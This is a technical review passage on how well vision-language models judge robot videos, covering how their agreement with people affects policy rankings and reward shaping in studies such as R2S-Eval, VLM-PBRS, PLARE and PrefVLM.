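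The models' average agreement with people was 8 points higher on the copied tasks than on LIBERO. The mix of successes and failures was the same in both settings, and people were unanimous about equally often, so neither explains the difference. A plausible explanation is that failed attempts on the copied tasks looked very different from one another, which made them easier to compare.

### Higher agreement did not produce a better ranking

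To rank the policies, the researchers had each VLM make up to 2,000 comparisons for each of the 15 possible pairs of policies, then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the results.

On LIBERO, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people most often (87.0%) and had a rank correlation of 0.813. Gemma3-4B agreed least often (78.0%) but had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.829. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.2, which is too weak with only eight data points to be evidence of a relationship in either direction.

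After 2,000 comparisons per pair of policies, all eight models ranked the policies in the same order: π0.5, π0, X-VLA, Nora-Long, SmolVLA, OpenVLA. They included one model that disagreed with people on 22% of pairs and another that disagreed on 13%. The models' rank correlations differ in the table because R2S-Eval averaged them over 16 checkpoints, from 500 to 2,000 comparisons.

R2S-Eval measured agreement against people's votes but compared policy rankings with success rates. A judge that copied people perfectly would also reward smooth movement, so it could rank a smoother policy above one that succeeds slightly more often, which would lower its rank correlation.

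This may have happened to X-VLA. The paper reports that X-VLA succeeded slightly more often than π0.5 on LIBERO, but the VLMs preferred π0.5, which the researchers attribute to its better execution. The fitted scores imply that π0.5 won only 53% to 54% of the comparisons between the two, but that margin is larger than the researchers' estimate of the sampling error. The estimate is somewhat too low because it treats every comparison as independent, even though each LIBERO video appeared in about five. Still, all eight VLMs put X-VLA third by a similar margin, so more comparisons probably wouldn't change its rank.

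Either π0.5 moves better, or the eight models share a bias in its favour. There are far too few human votes to tell which explanation is right. The 200 votes come to about 13 per pair of policies if spread evenly over the 15 pairs. Detecting a 53% preference between π0.5 and X-VLA would take roughly 1,000 votes on that pair alone.

### How averaging hides wrong choices

Random errors on individual pairs shrink a policy's lead but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. If people prefer policy A to policy B in a share w of pairs, and the judge matches people on a share a of pairs, it will prefer A in this share:

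observed share = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2)

If people prefer A in 60% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them 78% of the time will choose A in 55.6% of pairs, and one that agrees 87% of the time will choose it in 57.4%. Over 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so both judges will almost certainly rank A first.

The better judge still has the advantage of needing fewer comparisons. The judge with 87% agreement needs about 175 comparisons to put A's lead outside the usual 95% margin of error, and the one with 78% needs about 300. R2S-Eval made at least 500 per pair of policies at every checkpoint, so the difference between its judges is unlikely to have much effect on the ranking.

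Some of the models' errors in R2S-Eval came from the order of the two descriptions. When R2S-Eval swapped them, the models kept the same preference in 91.5% of pairs. In the other 8.5%, the preference changed with the order, so it could match a human vote in only one of the two orders. If the same rate holds for the human-labelled pairs, order alone accounts for disagreement on about 4% of them, nearly half of the 9% on which the average model disagreed with people on the copied tasks. Because R2S-Eval assigned the positions at random, these errors favour no policy and largely cancel out in the ranking.

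Systematic errors can reverse a ranking even when agreement is high. Suppose people prefer A to B in 52% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of pairs, but all its errors favour B, perhaps because B moves more smoothly. The judge will prefer A in only 47% of pairs and rank B first. A judge with 60% agreement and random errors would eventually rank A first, but would need about 60,000 comparisons to do so with confidence.

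Studies of automated text judges have found both patterns. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), a collection of model-generated relevance labels for search results, one group of submissions had a kappa of only about 0.18 with human labels, but its rankings of search systems had correlations above 0.9 with rankings based on human labels.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that model judges can't be relied on to rank chatbots as users do. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted, and used each model's choices to rank nine chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 with the users' votes, and its ranking was close to theirs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17.

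The study also examined how much more comparisons help, using 23 pairs of chatbots for which the users had a clear favourite. Flash-Lite needed only 25 comparisons per pair to reliably identify the favourite in 22 pairs. Luna failed on 16 of the 23 even with 100 comparisons per pair, because its overall preference was either too close to even or for the wrong chatbot.

In that study, better agreement went with better rankings. The judges' kappas ranged widely, from almost zero to 0.30. R2S-Eval's judges were all much better than chance. On LIBERO, their agreement rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.56 to 0.74 if both answers were equally common. These aren't directly comparable with the chatbot figures, since a single user's vote is a noisier reference than a majority of three. Still, R2S-Eval's results suggest only that improving agreement from 78% to 87% may not matter for ranking.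 It had no judge poor enough to show how rankings would change if agreement fell to 60%.

### What a ranking of six policies can show

Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings of n policies, without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a policy's positions in the two rankings. For six policies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one position, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.943. No value between 0.943 and 1 is possible for a single ranking.

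On the copied tasks, six of the eight models have a correlation of 0.943 and the other two have 1.000. X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 140 real trials and π0.5 succeeded in 89. Ranking π0.5 first lowers a model's correlation by 0.057, but the real trials could easily have put these two in the wrong order.

The paper's detailed scores also conflict with its correlations for one model. LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B has an average correlation of 1.000, which requires a perfect ranking at every checkpoint, but its listed scores put π0.5 ahead of X-VLA. Gemma3-12B shows the reverse, with scores in the perfect order but a correlation of 0.943. The paper may have swapped two entries. Whatever the cause, the difference between 0.943 and 1.000 doesn't show which model is the better judge.

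The large gap between the three strong and three weak policies also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. A judge that separated the two groups but ordered the policies within each group at random would average a correlation of 0.77, and would reach at least 0.943 about 14% of the time. The eight models did better, but much of their score came from distinguishing policies that succeed more than half the time from policies that almost always fail.

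Small numbers of policies also make it hard to tell whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same agreement rates as their real ones but made random errors, and every real judge's tau was within the range that the simulated judges produced. They point out that this doesn't show the real errors were random. A ranking of nine chatbots can't distinguish the two kinds of error, and R2S-Eval had only six policies.

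A more informative test would check whether a VLM tends to favour particular policies when it disagrees with people. On LIBERO, the average model disagreed with the majority on about 34 pairs, or roughly two for each pair of policies, which is too few to show a pattern.

### RobotArena ∞ compares rankings, not choices

RobotArena ∞ also compares a VLM's ranking with one from human preferences, but its VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored clips one at a time instead of choosing between them. It collected an average of about 580 human votes per pair of policies, versus about 13 in each of R2S-Eval's settings.

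The human votes are fairly reliable. Crowdworkers watched two videos without knowing which policies they showed, and had to describe both attempts before voting. Jangir and colleagues report that these written explanations made the votes more accurate. To take part, workers had to judge at least 8 of 10 test pairs correctly. The researchers chose pairs with clear differences, so the test mostly screened out people who weren't paying attention rather than people who were poor at judging close pairs.

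The VLM's ranking is harder to interpret because its match with the human ranking isn't an entirely independent check. Gemini gave each frame a progress score, and the researchers averaged the scores over the last 30% of the recording. They chose this measure after finding that it matched human progress scores well.

Jangir and colleagues also found that Gemini's scores matched human scores better when it had the simulator's data on the robot and the objects than when it had images alone. A VLM that has only the video, like those in R2S-Eval, might therefore produce a worse ranking.

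One result shows how a ranking like this could contain a systematic error. In scenes based on RH20T, a collection of robot recordings, the policy Octo scored much higher than the others. It slowly lowered its arm to the workbench and succeeded because the target object happened to be in the way, while the other policies explored more but failed. Gemini's scores were arguably correct, since the robot did make progress, but the same movement would fail if the object were somewhere else. Jangir and colleagues don't report whether people preferred Octo's videos in these scenes.

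The researchers could calculate an agreement rate from the study's data by checking, for each pair of videos people voted on, whether the preferred video also had the higher progress score. *TrustRoboReward* found that VLMs' direct choices between robot videos matched human experts better than their separate scores did, so a rate calculated from RobotArena ∞'s scores would probably understate how often Gemini's direct choices match people's.

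## What happened when VLM-PBRS trained on labels close to chance

Every judge in R2S-Eval matched people on at least 78% of pairs, and R2S-Eval used its judges only to rank finished policies. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained new policies on far worse labels. Their small open VLMs matched oracle labels on between 48% and 75% of pairs, depending on the task, while a judge that ignored the images would have matched about half. Their method, VLM-PBRS, still beat the same learning algorithm without labels on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two with the lowest agreement.

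VLM-PBRS can tolerate bad labels because they don't define the goal. The simulator also gives the robot a true reward of 1 for every time step that the target object spends in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that most early attempts earn nothing. A robot learning to open a door, for example, gets no sign of which attempts came closer until it opens the door by chance. In many runs with the sparse reward alone, the robot never earned a point. VLM-PBRS uses the labels to give the robot hints about its progress.

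VLM-PBRS needs a true reward. A simulator can easily check whether a door is open, but a real robot would need a sensor, a person or another model to do it. RL-VLM-F works without any true reward, so VLM-PBRS solves an easier problem.

### How the labels become hints

VLM-PBRS collects labels on pairs of images and trains a network on them much as RL-VLM-F does. To save computing time, Müller and Kudenko have the VLM write its comparison and its label in a single reply. The program requests 20 labels every 4,000 time steps, or about 5,000 labels over a full run of a million steps.

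The program rescales the network's score to between 0 and 0.9. The result is the potential Φ(s), an estimate of how close state s is to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, its reward is

true reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments, which makes a reward worth a little less for each step the robot waits for it. Suppose a closed drawer has a potential of 0.2 and a half-open one has 0.6. Opening the drawer halfway in one step adds 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394 to the reward, and closing it again adds 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.402. Single steps in such a loop can add to the reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

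Earlier ways of adding hints to a reward often failed because an area offered a bonus and leaving it carried no penalty, so the learner could gain reward by returning again and again. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures to bonuses that were not differences in potential, and proved that adding such differences leaves the best policies unchanged.

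### Why the best policies stay the same

Suppose the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N in one attempt. With discounting, the hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every potential between the first and last cancels the same way, which leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The robot can't influence Φ(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet, but it can influence where the attempt ends, so the potential of the final state has to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. One ending has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step into the good ending is worth 100 + 9.9 = 109.9, while the last step into the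 bad one is worth 990. If both potentials are set to zero, the steps are worth 100 and 0.

With that rule in place, the hints lower the total reward of every attempt from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so they can't change the order of the policies, even if Φ ranks the states in reverse order.

Adding the learned score directly to the true reward has no such guarantee. Suppose the VLM's mistakes produce a score of 0.9 for the arm's starting position and 0 everywhere else. A robot that reaches the goal after 50 steps and stays there until step 500 gets a discounted total of about 60. A robot that never moves gets 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of about 89, so the best policy is to do nothing. With the same score used as a potential, the first robot's total is about 59 and the second's is −0.9.

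VLM-PBRS retrains Φ as new labels come in. Each time, it recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, so they all come from the current potential. Devlin and Kudenko also proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the best policies stay the same when the potential changes during learning.

None of these proofs guarantees that a training run will find the best policy within a million steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a range of learning algorithms, a fixed potential has the same effect as a starting guess about how much reward each action will lead to. A bad guess slows learning, but experience eventually corrects it.

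The scale of the potential also affects learning speed. Müller and Kudenko explained in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that reaching the goal should still earn a positive reward after the hint is added. VLM-PBRS therefore keeps Φ below 0.9. In the worst case, the robot steps from a state with a potential of nearly 0.9 into a goal state with a potential near 0, and still receives a reward of about 0.1.

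Some earlier evidence suggests that wrong hints can be useful. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents plans with missing, unnecessary or wrongly ordered steps. When the potential was implemented correctly, these plans could help about as much as they did in a rival method designed for faulty plans. But a plan with a few wrong steps still contains a lot of correct information, and labels that match the oracle half the time may not.

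### Agreement on seven tasks

Four of the tasks come from Meta-World. The other three come from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of objects irrelevant to the task. The VLM was Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen.

To measure agreement, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert policies run for 50 time steps. They had the VLM compare every ordered pair of images, including each image with itself, which made 10,000 comparisons per task. The oracle picks the image in which the object is closer to its goal position. If that distance is the same in both, usually because the robot hasn't moved the object yet, it picks the image in which the gripper is closer to the object. These labels don't include the grasping bonus that may have distorted the oracle labels for Sweep Into.

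A judge that always picked the second image would score 49.5%. It would be right on half of the 9,900 comparisons between different images and wrong on all 100 comparisons of an image with itself, where the correct answer is "no difference".

| Task | VLM | Agreement (%) | Abstentions (%) | VLM-PBRS compared with the sparse reward | Learned reward added directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-open | Ovis2 | 47.7 | 1.0 | Slightly better | Apparently harmful |
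| Door-open | Ovis2 | 48.5 | 0.3 | Slightly better | Apparently harmful |
| Window-open | Ovis2 | 54.7 | 0 | Better | Helped |
| Button-press | Ovis2 | 59.4 | 0 | Better | Interfered |
| Light-switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4 | 7.1 | Better | Interfered |
| Top-burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2 | 5.6 | Better | Interfered |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3 | 6.1 | Better | Helped |

On every Meta-World task, Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

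The agreement rates exclude abstentions. Müller and Kudenko suggest that fewer abstentions from a given VLM could indicate better labels. The figures for Ovis2 fit this, but Qwen3-VL had both more abstentions and higher agreement on microwave than on top-burner.

The rates are also less precise than 10,000 independent comparisons would give, because each image appears in 199 comparisons and all 100 images come from only two to four expert runs. If the arm hides the handle in a few frames, hundreds of labels could be wrong for the same reason. The 47.7% for drawer-open is therefore poor evidence that Ovis2 does worse than guessing.

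The kitchen tasks have the three highest rates, possibly in part because of their prompt. It instructed Qwen3-VL to compare gripper positions if the object was in the same state in both images, which is also how the oracle breaks ties. The Meta-World prompt asked only which image better achieved the goal. If the drawer is closed in both images, "no difference" is a valid answer to that question, but the oracle still picks one image.

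### Agreement set beside learning

Müller and Kudenko measured learning by the discounted total of the true reward, averaged over five runs. They compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone and with a hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the gripper and the object. They also tested a version of RL-VLM-F that adds the learned score directly to the sparse reward and uses the same small VLMs and single prompt as VLM-PBRS. Its failures are therefore weak evidence against the original RL-VLM-F, which used larger models.

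On button-press and window-open, VLM-PBRS came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. On button-press, the agent learned faster than with the hand-written reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that the hand-written reward isn't a difference in potential, so it can favour a policy that isn't the best for the task.

Agreement was higher in the kitchen, but learning there was slower and less reliable, probably because the tasks are harder. The kitchen robot has more joints to control, and its state takes 59 numbers to describe instead of 18.

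On drawer-open and door-open, where agreement was at chance, VLM-PBRS improved slightly on the sparse reward, but the difference could easily be luck. With the sparse reward, a run either reaches the goal by accident and then learns quickly, or never reaches it and scores zero, so one more successful run out of five would raise the average noticeably.

When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly, higher agreement did not reliably lead to better results. Adding the score helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on window-open, where agreement was 54.7%, but it interfered with learning on top-burner, where agreement was 70.2%.

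These two tasks used different VLMs, prompts and robots, so the comparison can't show that agreement is unimportant. Comparing only tasks that share all three gives mixed results. In the kitchen, the direct reward helped on the task with the highest agreement and interfered on the other two, as expected if accurate labels matter. In Meta-World, it helped on window-open but interfered on button-press, where agreement was almost 5 points higher.

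The agreement rates may also differ from those during training, because the test used images from expert runs. An expert reaches the goal within 50 steps, so the images cover the whole range of progress. Early in training, the robot mostly moves its arm near a closed drawer, and the oracle's choice depends on which image has the gripper closer to the handle. Ovis2 may well be worse at comparing these images. Later, a robot stuck in an odd position may produce images unlike any in the expert runs. Müller and Kudenko don't report agreement on the pairs that the VLMs labelled during training.

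### Oracle labels with a fixed share of errors

A second experiment avoids most of these problems by removing the VLM. Müller and Kudenko trained Φ on oracle labels for door-open and flipped each label at random with a fixed probability, such as 40% to get 60% accuracy. They did 20 training runs at each level of accuracy, all with the same task, robot and learning algorithm.

Policies generally learned faster when the labels were more accurate. The paper reports improvements over the sparse reward when labels were at least 60% accurate. These results are much better evidence that label accuracy matters than the comparison between tasks, because only the accuracy changed.

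The robot learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. In that case, Φ is highest when the door is shut and the gripper is far away, so the hints penalize progress. But moving from the highest potential to the lowest reduces the robot's reward by at most 0.9, less than the true reward for one step with the door open. Once the robot has opened the door by accident, the true reward quickly outweighs the hints.

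The paper reports that runs with label accuracy below 50% tended to do worse than the sparse reward early in training, but also that all the VLM-PBRS runs outperformed the sparse reward. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if the runs with mostly wrong labels started slowly and finished ahead. The paper also says that improvements begin at 60% accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation unless that figure refers only to early training.

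Müller and Kudenko suspect that wrong labels, if they did help, made the robot explore more efficiently, though not towards the goal. One possible mechanism, which the paper doesn't test, is that staying in a state with potential Φ changes the reward by 0.99Φ − Φ, a loss of up to 0.009 per step. Before the first success, the sparse reward is zero whatever the robot does, while this loss slightly favours moving to another state.

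### Random flips and the VLM's own mistakes

The 60% figure can't be used as a minimum for a VLM's agreement rate because it comes from one task, with errors that were equally likely on every pair. A VLM's errors follow patterns, which can make them more or less harmful than random errors.

Ovis2's tendency to choose the second image is fairly harmless. Because the program puts the images in random order, this tendency weakens the hints, much as random flips do, but doesn't make them systematically wrong.

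The published counts allow an estimate of how accurate Ovis2 was when it departed from this habit and chose the first image. Always choosing the second image would give 4,950 right answers, and each choice of the first image instead adds or subtracts one. On window-open, Ovis2 chose the first image 639 times and got about 5,470 answers right, 520 more than 4,950. About 580 of the 639 choices (91%) must therefore have been right.

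So on window-open, Ovis2 was usually right when it did not give its usual answer. This may explain why its labels helped even as a direct reward, despite an agreement rate of only 54.7%. The same calculation gives about 76% for button-press, 45% for door-open and only about a third for drawer-open, where most of these choices favoured the wrong image. These estimates rest on two expert runs per task, so a few unusual images could change them a lot.

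Mistakes like those on drawer-open may be the more harmful kind. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer and the solid black door with its odd handle may look unlike anything in the VLM's training data. If the VLM consistently misjudges the same images, Φ will peak in the wrong place and the robot will head there. When the learned score is added directly to the reward, the robot gets more reward for every step it stays at the false peak. VLM-PBRS removes that incentive to stay, but the robot can still lose a lot of training time around the peak.

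Two further experiments are consistent with errors that aren't purely random. Müller and Kudenko tried a training formula designed for randomly wrong labels, but it didn't improve learning on any of the four Meta-World tasks. They suggest this may be because Ovis2 tends to prefer the second image. They also varied the number of labels per batch. Five gave the worst results, but 10, 20 and 40 gave similar learning speeds. If the errors were random, more labels should have helped to average them out, although by that point something else, such as how quickly the robot explores, may have been limiting its progress.

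The flip experiment includes one fully systematic case, the runs in which every label was wrong, but not the case most like a real VLM, in which labels are mostly right but reliably wrong about certain images. Researchers could test that case by flipping only the labels for pairs in which, for example, the gripper hides the handle, and comparing the results with random flips at the same overall accuracy.

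## Whether higher agreement produces better trained policies

An agreement rate measures how often labels are wrong, but the effect of those errors on a trained policy depends on which trajectories are mislabeled. More labels can average out random errors, but not systematic ones.

### What random errors cost

Suppose error-free labels would favour clip B over clip A with probability p, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a labeller gives the correct label with probability a on every pair. It favours B in two cases. Either B is the correct answer and the labeller gets it right, which has probability ap, or A is the correct answer and the labeller gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − p). The labeller therefore favours B with probability

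q = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides and collecting terms gives

q − 1/2 = (2a − 1)(p − 1/2)

Labelling errors shrink the margin between two options, as they shrank a policy's lead in the R2S-Eval rankings. If error-free labels would favour B over A 60% of the time, a labeller with 70% accuracy favours B 54% of the time. If accuracy is below 50%, the order reverses.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. When q is near 1/2, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n for n labels, so the number of labels needed for the same confidence grows as 1/(2a − 1)². Compared with error-free labels, that is about 1.6 times as many at 90% accuracy, 6 times at 70% and 25 times at 60%. In the example with p at 60%, B's lead needs about 90 error-free labels to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, compared with 150 labels at 90% accuracy, 600 at 70% and 2,400 at 60%.

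Few training programs label the same pair hundreds of times. Instead, the reward model averages labels across clips that it represents similarly. A model trained on labels with random errors learns the same reward, but with smaller differences between clips. At 70% accuracy, a true difference of 1 in total reward shrinks to about 0.37, but the better clip still scores higher. The VLM-PBRS experiment with randomly flipped labels is consistent with this, since its policies generally learned faster when fewer labels were wrong.

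### An error that more labels can't fix

In a hypothetical task, a robot has to pick up a cup, and a labeller compares pairs of its trajectories. In 90% of the pairs, the gripper is nowhere near the cup in at least one trajectory, and the labeller always chooses correctly. The other 10% compare a trajectory where the gripper hovers just above the cup with one where it grasps the cup. The labeller always prefers hovering in these pairs, perhaps because the closed fingers hide the cup from the camera.

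This labeller agrees with the reference on 90% of pairs but gets all of the most important pairs wrong. The learned reward rises as the gripper approaches the cup, peaks when the gripper is just above it and drops when the fingers close, so the policy learns to hover. The robot would learn to grasp from a labeller that is right on only 70% of pairs, if the errors were random and there were enough labels.

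The damage depends partly on how the labeller ranks what comes after the grasp. If it correctly prefers a lifted cup to a hovering gripper, lifting earns more reward than hovering, but the policy must first go through the grasp, which earns less. Early in training, the policy may never hold the cup long enough to reach the higher reward.

The agreement rate might improve while this happens. A policy that always hovers produces hardly any new clips of grasping, so the pairs the labeller gets wrong become rare. Someone who checked only the latest labels could find almost no errors.

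### Three tasks with 70% agreement

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* reports agreement rates and policy results for the same four Meta-World tasks. Its method, PLARE, trains the policy without a reward model, by making the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the other clip. The clips came from 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. Google's Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of clips per task, using the first, middle and last frame of each clip.

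The researchers checked Gemini's answers against "ground-truth" labels, but the paper doesn't describe the rule that produced them. They also trained some policies on the ground-truth labels and others to imitate the recordings without labels. The last three columns of the table show success rates in percent.

| Task | Agreement (%) | "No preference" answers (%) | Imitation | Gemini's labels | Ground-truth labels |
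|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.4 | 11.4 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 80.7 | 35.5 | 39.1 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70.0 | 10.3 | 57.5 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Agreement was highest on Plate Slide, where policies trained on Gemini's labels did as well as those trained on ground-truth labels. The other three tasks had almost the same agreement but very different results. Gemini's labels produced 92% of the ground-truth labels' improvement over imitation on Drawer Open, but about half on Sweep Into and Door Open.

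If the errors were random, 10,000 labels at 70% accuracy would be about as informative as 1,600 error-free ones on each of these three tasks. Sweep Into and Door Open may need more labels than that, and Gemini's errors on them may also be more systematic. Training on ground-truth labels with 30% flipped at random would help separate these explanations. If those policies did much better than the ones trained on Gemini's labels, the difference would be due to the pattern of Gemini's errors rather than their number.

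Sweep Into is also the task on which RL-VLM-F's policies did better with VLM labels than with oracle labels. In PLARE's test, however, the VLM labels fell 18.5 points short, so RL-VLM-F's result doesn't show that VLMs generally judge this task better than a computed reference does.

The comparison with ground-truth labels slightly favours PLARE, because the researchers picked the best of four dropout rates for each task but don't report a similar search for the policies trained on ground-truth labels. The dropout rate is the share of the network switched off at random during training to keep it from memorising bad labels. With a rate of 0.25 on every task, PLARE would have scored 56.3% on Plate Slide, slightly below the ground-truth result instead of slightly above it.

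The training method also mattered. A version of RL-VLM-F, which trains a reward model first, used the same Gemini labels, so the agreement rate was identical. It reached 67.4% on Drawer Open, 17.5 points below PLARE. RL-VLM-F was designed to collect new experience as it learns, and the paper suggests that it needed more tuning to work on fixed recordings.

Dropping Gemini's "no preference" answers also helped a little. When the researchers kept these pairs and labelled the two clips as equally good, success fell by 1 to 5 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but success fell on all four tasks.

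PLARE also worked on a real Sawyer arm, which learned to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer. A person controlled the arm for 100 recorded attempts, about 60% of them successful, and Gemini labeled 1,000 pairs from the recordings. In ten trials per method, PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks. This shows that VLM labels can be useful outside a simulator. But the paper gives no agreement rate for the real recordings and doesn't compare the results with those from human labels, so it's unclear how accurate Gemini's labels were or how much human labels would have improved the results.

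### Eight sources of labels for one learner

PLARE used a single labeller, so its results can't show what happens when only the labeller changes. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained policies on labels from eight sources, using one learning algorithm and 100 labels per task. One source is VLP, a model they trained to compare robot videos. The others are older models, such as CLIP, that score how well images or video match a goal, and the clip with the higher score is labelled as preferred. None of the eight is a general VLM that answers questions in text, so these figures can show only how label accuracy relates to policy success.

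The reference labels came from the simulator's reward. The table averages results over five Meta-World tasks, and its first row shows the same algorithm's results with the reference labels. VLM-RM is a version of CLIP with an adjustable correction, and Liu and colleagues tested it at two correction strengths.

| Source of labels | Average agreement (%) | Average policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|
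| Simulator's reward | 100 | 62.9 |
| VLP | 97.4 | 71.0 |
| R3M | 85.0 | 60.4 |
| VIP | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| LIV | 62.2 | 51.9 |
| VLM-RM (0.0) | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| CLIP | 57.4 | 53.6 |
| RoboCLIP | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| VLM-RM (1.0) | 38.0 | 42.2 |

Across the eight sources, the correlation between average agreement and average success is 0.93, mostly because of the sources at the extremes. Among the five sources with agreement between 52% and 67%, success rates were all 52% to 57% and did not improve with higher agreement. This is probably because these policies learned little from their labels and got most of their success from the recordings. By the random-error formula, 100 labels at 60% accuracy are worth only about four error-free ones.

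The correlation also varies by task. It is 0.96 on Button Press, 0.89 on Door Close and 0.71 on Window Open, but 0.25 on Drawer Close and −0.29 on Faucet Close. With only eight sources, a correlation weaker than about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

On Faucet Close, the labels hardly mattered. VLM-RM's labels at strength 0.0 were right on only 25% of pairs, yet policies trained on them succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for policies trained on the simulator's own labels. A different learning algorithm, which PLARE builds on, reached 80% with the simulator's labels. The learning algorithm therefore limited the success rate, and better labels could not have raised it much.

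On Button Press, VLP's labels differed from the simulator's on only 7 of the 100 pairs, but policies trained on VLP's labels succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those trained on the simulator's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward for this task, like the one for Sweep Into, doesn't quite represent the goal. If they are right, a few labels on important pairs can make a large difference even when overall agreement is high. With so few labels, though, the gap might also shrink if the researchers drew another 100 pairs.

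### Labels that failed without human correction

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, found that robots trained only on a pretrained model's labels learned almost nothing. Their method, PrefVLM, has a model label most of the pairs and sends some of the uncertain ones to people. They tested it on five Meta-World tasks that involve opening or closing a door, drawer or window.

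The model was LIV, one of the eight sources in the table above. LIV only scores how well an image matches a sentence, so it can't describe two clips and compare them as Gemini or GPT-4V can. PrefVLM adds up LIV's scores over the 50 time steps of each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. (The rule printed in the paper actually prefers the lower total, presumably by a slip of notation.)

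The paper doesn't report how often these labels were right. Liu and colleagues tested LIV on two of the same tasks, and its labels were right on 39% of pairs for Drawer Close and 16% for Window Open. Their goal descriptions and clips differed from PrefVLM's, so the rates may not carry over exactly. But if LIV also ranked the clips backwards in PrefVLM's tests, more labels would have made the policies worse.

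Ghosh and colleagues also tried to filter out bad labels automatically by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. Their program keeps a label if the two roughly match and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand. This didn't fix the policies. The reward model had learned from the same bad labels, so the filter could keep wrong labels and reverse correct ones.

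PrefVLM succeeded by adding human labels, which it uses both to train the reward model and to adjust LIV to the task. It matched or beat PEBBLE, an earlier method that doesn't use a VLM, with 1,000 human labels to PEBBLE's 2,000. When LIV had already been adjusted to a related task, 500 were enough. The adjusted model's labels therefore helped, even though the original model's labels had failed.

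It isn't clear that people provided any of the labels. The paper refers to "human feedback" throughout but doesn't describe any annotators, instructions or labelling software. It also doesn't mention a simulated teacher. The main comparison covers five tasks with five training runs each, and would have taken 100,000 labels for PrefVLM and the two versions of PEBBLE. At 12 seconds a pair, that is over 330 hours of work, with the requests spread throughout training. A program more likely computed the labels from the simulator's reward. If so, the experiment shows the value of adding accurate labels, without the mistakes and disagreements real people would introduce.

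### When labels are scarce

Accurate labels may also fail to produce a good policy if there are too few of them. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared RL-VLM-F with their own method, ERL-VLM, in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. In ERL-VLM, the VLM rates one clip at a time on a scale such as bad, average or good. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

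With 10,000 queries per task, RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM on Meta-World's Drawer Open. It nearly failed in ALFRED, a simulated home where an agent moves around a kitchen and handles objects. The 1,500 queries there covered 20 tasks, or 75 comparisons per task. Luu and colleagues attribute the poor result to having so few comparisons, because each one carries little information.

The formula makes this plausible. Even at 90% accuracy, 75 labels would be equivalent to 48 error-free ones, and at 70% accuracy they would be equivalent to only 12. However, all 20 tasks shared one reward model, so it could have learned something about picking up a mug from labels on picking up a bowl.

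The two methods made the same number of queries, but ERL-VLM could get more feedback from each one. In ALFRED, it prompts the VLM to rate every step in a clip, so a single reply can contain a dozen ratings, while a comparison yields one label. ALFRED was also harder to judge, since the VLM had to follow a moving camera through several actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how RL-VLM-F would have done with more comparisons, or whether ratings are better than comparisons when both supply the same number of labels.

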